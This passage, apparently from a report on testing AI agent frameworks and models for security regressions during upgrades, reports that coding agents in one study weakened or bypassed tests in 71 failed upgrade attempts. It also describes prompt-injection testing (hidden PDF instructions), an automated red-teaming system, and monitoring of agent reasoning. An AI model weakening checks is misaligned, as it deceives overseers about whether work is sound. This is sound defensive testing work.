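The team should test each difference in the record, checking whether the calculator can now reach dangerous functions, whether the debug page responds to a caller who hasn't logged in, and whether the new PDF parser has known flaws.

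The team then compares the code. For every security fix in the new release, someone should read the change, state the rule it enforces, and search for other code that reaches the same operation. Garware used this method to find PraisonAI's second tool loader, which the framework's developers had missed. The search takes skill and time, and none of the studies reports how much time. A team that can't search the whole framework can start with the sinks its own agent can reach.

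### Which combinations to test

The number of possible tests grows quickly. In version 2.6 the repairs assistant has four entry points (emails, PDFs, suppliers' web pages and the debug page) and four sinks (reading a file, writing a file, contacting an internal address and running code), which makes 16 paths. If four on-or-off settings affect these paths, there are 2⁴ = 16 configurations and 256 tests for each version.

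If each test takes two seconds and needs no model, all 256 finish in under nine minutes and the team can simply run them. When there are too many, pairwise testing reduces the number of configurations. It includes every combination of values for any two settings, and for four on-or-off settings five configurations are enough:

- all four off;
- each of the four configurations with exactly one setting off.

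None of these five configurations has all four settings on, so testing could miss a flaw that needs several conditions together, such as LangChain's CVE-2026-44843. The team should always add its production configuration, and the framework's default if that is different.

### Separating the framework from the model

A boundary test sends a forbidden action straight to the framework and checks whether the framework blocks it. The three-verdict method suits boundary tests. A model test sends the agent an ordinary input that contains an attack and measures how often the attack works.

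The team needs both, because a model's refusal can hide a missing check, while boundary tests don't measure how easily an attacker can steer the new model. Zhou also divides tests by the layer they cover, which can be the rules that restrict the assistant, the code that connects the model to prompts and documents, or the whole application. The framework is a reasoned proposal based on a synthesis of earlier work and one case study of an assistant in a clinical research product.

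A recorded run can serve as a middle option between the two kinds of test. The team saves the tool calls a model made on the old version and feeds them to the new one. This gives realistic inputs without the model's randomness, although the new version might prompt the model differently and get different calls. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that reproducing an agent's failure means controlling, replaying or at least logging the random parts of a run, and that current testing frameworks give limited support for this. The team may therefore have to build its own logging.

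### How many runs a model test needs

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in a PDF, runs the assistant on it 60 times, and the assistant never obeys. If the attack's true success rate were p, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The attack could therefore still work up to about 4.9% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who sent 20 such PDFs would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. These figures hold only if the runs are independent, and only for the wording the tester used.

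Comparing two versions takes more runs. Suppose the attack works 5% of the time on the old version and 10% on the new one. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of runs for each version is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.10 and p̄ = 0.075 is their average. This gives about 435 runs per version, or 870 in total. With 60 runs per version, the tester would detect the doubling only about 18% of the time. Large changes are much easier to see, and a jump from 5% to 50% would show up in about 15 runs per version.

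Testing many paths also produces false alarms. If the assistant has 12 paths that pass through the model and the upgrade changes none of them, 12 separate tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The tester can handle this by using fresh runs to repeat any test that indicates a change.

Testing twelve paths with 435 runs on each of two versions takes 10,440 runs, and the cost depends heavily on the agent. Bhardwaj (2026) describes *AgentAssay*, a system for regression testing of agents, and puts complex runs on leading models at $5 to $15 each, which would make the total $52,200 to $156,600. Bhardwaj's own experiments used much simpler tasks and cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents a run. At that price, the 10,440 runs would cost about $310.

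Bhardwaj also estimates that detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. That figure fits a fall from 90% to 80% when the tester already knows the 90% rate exactly. A tester who has to measure both versions needs about 217 runs on each.

### Running fewer model tests

One way to save runs is to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. AgentAssay uses a method from the statistician Abraham Wald, the sequential probability ratio test, which can be worked by hand for the example above. Take the old rate of 5% as known, and ask whether the new version's rate is 5% or 10%:

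1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each successful attack, multiply the ratio by 0.10/0.05 = 2.
3. After each failed attack, multiply it by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947.
4. Stop and conclude that the rate has risen if the ratio reaches 16.
5. Stop and conclude that it hasn't if the ratio falls to 0.21.

The limits of 16 and 0.21 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real rise. If every attack fails, the test stops after 29 runs, and mixed results take longer. In Bhardwaj's experiments, the method cut the number of runs by 78%. They covered online shopping, customer support and code generation, so they measured how well agents did their jobs, not how well they resisted attacks.

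AgentAssay can also reduce each run to a "fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing which tools the agent used and how. In one experiment, comparing fingerprints detected 86% of behaviour changes, while counting passes and failures detected none. A changed fingerprint shows only that the agent behaves differently, so someone still has to find out whether the difference matters for security. An "inconclusive" verdict in AgentAssay means that the tester needs more runs, whereas in Garware's method it means that the test itself failed.

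Another way is to run only part of the test set. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its 519-question benchmark took about three hours to run. They used the earlier half of 574 past runs to choose questions and the later half to check how well a partial run predicted the full score.

| Method, with 200 of 519 questions | Average error in the pass rate, in percentage points |
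|---|---|
| Adaptive: choose each question from the answers so far | 1.03 |
| Fixed: the same questions each time, spread evenly by difficulty | 1.40 |
| Random | 1.79 |

She and Lin deployed the fixed set, although it was less accurate, because it was simpler to operate and let developers compare results on the same questions across versions. It also worked about as well on five other families of agents without adjustment, with an error of 1.47 points. They recommend choosing the questions again after any material change to the model, prompts, tools or execution system, and running the full benchmark from time to time.

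This method is better for estimating an overall score than for testing security. If an upgrade opened one path out of 519, the pass rate would move by 0.19 percentage points, far less than the error of even the best method. She and Lin did not measure how many regressions the partial runs missed or whether they would have changed a release decision.

They also tried reusing old results for questions whose outcome rarely changed, which was the least accurate method for a given number of questions. It would be even worse for security, because an attack that the framework has blocked in every release has a stable result, so this method would skip the test that could reveal a deleted check. A team can sample its quality tests, but it should run every boundary test each time.

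*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft Research, looks for new failures on a limited budget. One model writes attacks, a second is the target, and a third judges the results. To choose which risk category to test next, CART draws a random number for each category from a distribution based on that category's record so far, then picks the category with the highest number. If a category has produced f failures in n tests, the distribution's average is (f + 1)/(n + 2). An untested category averages 50%, and one with no failures in ten tests averages about 8%, so CART soon moves on from categories that seem safe but can still return to them.

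Adaptive testing found more failures than replaying a fixed list of attacks, and the gap was largest for agents with tools, where the fixed list found almost none. CART has three drawbacks as a test of upgrades:

- Its tools are imitations that return prepared answers, so it never runs the framework's real file or network code.
- The choice of models changes the result. With the same attacker and target, the failure rate ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% depending on which model was the judge.
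- Two adaptive searches try different attacks, so a difference between two versions' failure rates might come from the search.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the rates do not estimate how often failures happen in real use, and they give no confidence intervals. It makes sense to let CART search for attacks on the new version, then run each one equally often on both versions. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest turning discoveries into regression tests.

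### When an upgrade breaks the application

Teams often put off upgrades because the last one broke something. In *SelfHeal*, Islam, Raza and Wardat (2026) studied 930 bugs that agent developers had reported on Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. Fixes that changed a package's version or corrected a reference to a moved module occurred mainly in LangChain projects. The most common remedies were pinning a version and updating import statements. Islam and colleagues blame the pace of LangChain's releases, which exceeded 45 versions in 2025.

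LangChain is also the most popular library for building agents, so part of the concentration reflects how many people use it. The study counts reported bugs and doesn't measure the share of upgrades that break an application. On Stack Overflow, crashes were more than ten times as common as wrong output. Teams notice when an upgrade causes a crash, but a security check can stop working without an error message, and such failures probably lead to few forum posts.

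Coding agents could take over some of the repair work. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, tested them on 203 real upgrades in which the new version required changes to the application's own code. They included an upgrade only if hidden tests failed without the developers' repair, passed with it, and failed again when they applied the repair but kept the old version. The agent received the old code and an instruction to upgrade, and had an hour to do it.

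GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, the best of ten combinations of model and agent software, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades. All ten failed on the same 65 upgrades. The most common failure, in 36.5% of the 1,262 failed attempts, was updating only some of the affected code. Written guidance to consult the migration notes and search the whole repository raised the number of upgrades the best combination completed by 15%, to roughly 115.

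Newer models have since superseded all of these and may do better. Only ten of the upgrades were in Python, the language of most frameworks discussed here, and the best agents completed six of those.

Two of the findings matter for security. An agent that updates four calls to a changed function but misses the fifth makes the same kind of mistake as a developer who leaves a sibling path open. In 71 of the failed attempts, the agent weakened or bypassed tests. A team that lets a coding agent carry out upgrades should keep its boundary tests where the agent can't edit them, and run them on the finished work.

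### Upgrade now, wait or stay pinned

Delaying upgrades can also protect a team from malicious releases. In March 2026, someone used a compromised account to publish versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, that installed a remote-access program. A project that accepted new versions immediately could have installed a malicious version before anyone reported it.

Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub projects that use Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted the cooldown option by the end of April 2026, usually with a seven-day delay. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could establish one, but of the 75 adoptions for security alone, 43 followed a warning from an automated checker. The popularity of a seven-day wait is therefore weak evidence that it works, and the researchers did not measure whether it prevented any attacks. A delay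 helps only if someone finds the malicious code in time. Scanners can find it while everyone waits, but users can report it only if some of them install the release early.

Pinning versions lets the team control when changes arrive. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a script for agents named a dependency without a version. An attacker could publish a malicious version of that package after reviewers had approved the script, and the script would fetch it on its next run. Pinning the version would have prevented this with little effort. But pinning also preserves any flaws in that version, and Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research that links outdated dependencies to security risk.

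The right choice depends on who can reach the flaw. Attackers tried Langflow's public-flow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure, so a seven-day wait would be a poor policy for a server on the open internet with a known flaw. For an internal assistant that reads only staff documents, a hasty upgrade may be the larger risk. The reachability formula suggests the following rule:

| Situation | Action | Risk that remains |
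|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can reach a published flaw | Close the entry point at once, or upgrade the same day after the boundary tests; run the model tests afterwards | The upgrade may break something or change how the model behaves |
| The version has a published flaw, but one of the conditions for reaching it is false | Stay pinned, run all the tests, then upgrade within days | Someone may make the condition true in the meantime |
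| The new release fixes no published flaw | Wait about a week, then test and upgrade | The release may contain a fix that nobody announced |
| Outsiders can reach a flaw that has no fix | Switch the feature off or restrict access to it | The team loses the feature |

This rule is a proposal. None of these studies compares the harm from different upgrade policies, and the one-week figure comes from common practice.

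A team that cannot tell whether outsiders can reach a flaw should assume they can. The repairs assistant reads email from anyone, so most flaws in its PDF parser would belong in the first row. A flaw in the debug page would move to the second row once the association blocked outside access to the page.

### The release gate and the way back

A release gate is a rule, set in advance, that decides whether a new version goes live. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes an automated gate for language-model applications with three possible decisions: promote the release, hold it, or roll back to the previous one. For an agent framework, the gate could work like this:

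- Hold the release if a boundary test finds a violation that the old version did not have.
- Hold it if a boundary test is inconclusive, until someone has repaired the test.
- If both versions have the same violation, don't hold the release for that reason, but protect the path in some other way.
- Hold it if the attack success rate may have risen by more than a margin chosen beforehand.

The wording of the last rule matters because a gate that passes every release with "no significant difference" is easier to pass with a small test. Suppose an attack works in 3 of 60 runs on the old version and 6 of 60 on the new one. Chance could easily explain the difference, but so could a real doubling of the rate. The gate should pass a release only if the results rule out an unacceptable rise. Otherwise, the team has to run more tests or knowingly accept the risk.

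Even a good gate will let some bad releases through. According to Luo and colleagues, Spotify reported in September 2026 that an automated dependency upgrade had passed its safety checks, then failed in production and affected users. A team can limit the damage by releasing the new version to a small share of users first.

Natanzi and Tang list insecure updates and the lack of a way to roll back as weaknesses of deployed systems. They recommend signed updates and safety regression tests, but their paper is a survey and doesn't test either. To roll back an agent, a team needs the old package, configuration and model name. It also needs a copy of the saved conversations, since the new release may have stored them in a form that the old one can't read.

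Rolling back also restores any flaw that the new release fixed, so the team may have to close an entry point at the same time. If an attacker's text entered the agent's memory while the new version was running, it will still be there after the rollback unless someone removes it. Rehearsing the rollback on a copy of the system would reveal most of these problems before an emergency.

### Suspending an agent after a model change

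Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a stricter rule for model upgrades. When a provider releases a new version of the model behind an agent, the institution would immediately suspend the agent, discard the old record of its normal behaviour, and restore the agent only if it passes validation again. Agents in the two highest-risk groups could not be exempt.

The record of normal behaviour comes from the reasoning the agent writes out before it acts. For the riskiest agents, the institution would collect at least 500 samples, and people would read at least 50 of them. A separate program turns each sample into a list of numbers, or vector, and the average of these vectors is the baseline. The institution would average later samples the same way and investigate if the two averages pointed in sufficiently different directions.

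An agent would be out of service until it passed the test. The provider would choose when the outage began, and every agent that used the same model would stop at once. The 500 samples would show how the agent reasons within its certified range of tasks, but they wouldn't measure how often a particular attack succeeds. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

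The researchers tested the proposal only in a simulation of 17 agents, using artificial vectors and no language model. The simulation shows that the calculations can separate changes the researchers introduced from ordinary variation, but it gives no evidence that suspension prevents harm. Suspension also would not begin if a provider changed the model without announcing a new version, although the comparison of averages might detect the change later.

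A team could get much of the benefit with less work. If the provider still offers the old model, the agent can keep using it while the team tests the new one. If not, the team can take away the agent's most dangerous tools until the tests are finished. The repairs assistant could keep reading emails and drafting work orders, with a staff member approving each order before the framework writes the file. Meanwhile, the team could concentrate on the model tests and on any check that reads the model's output.
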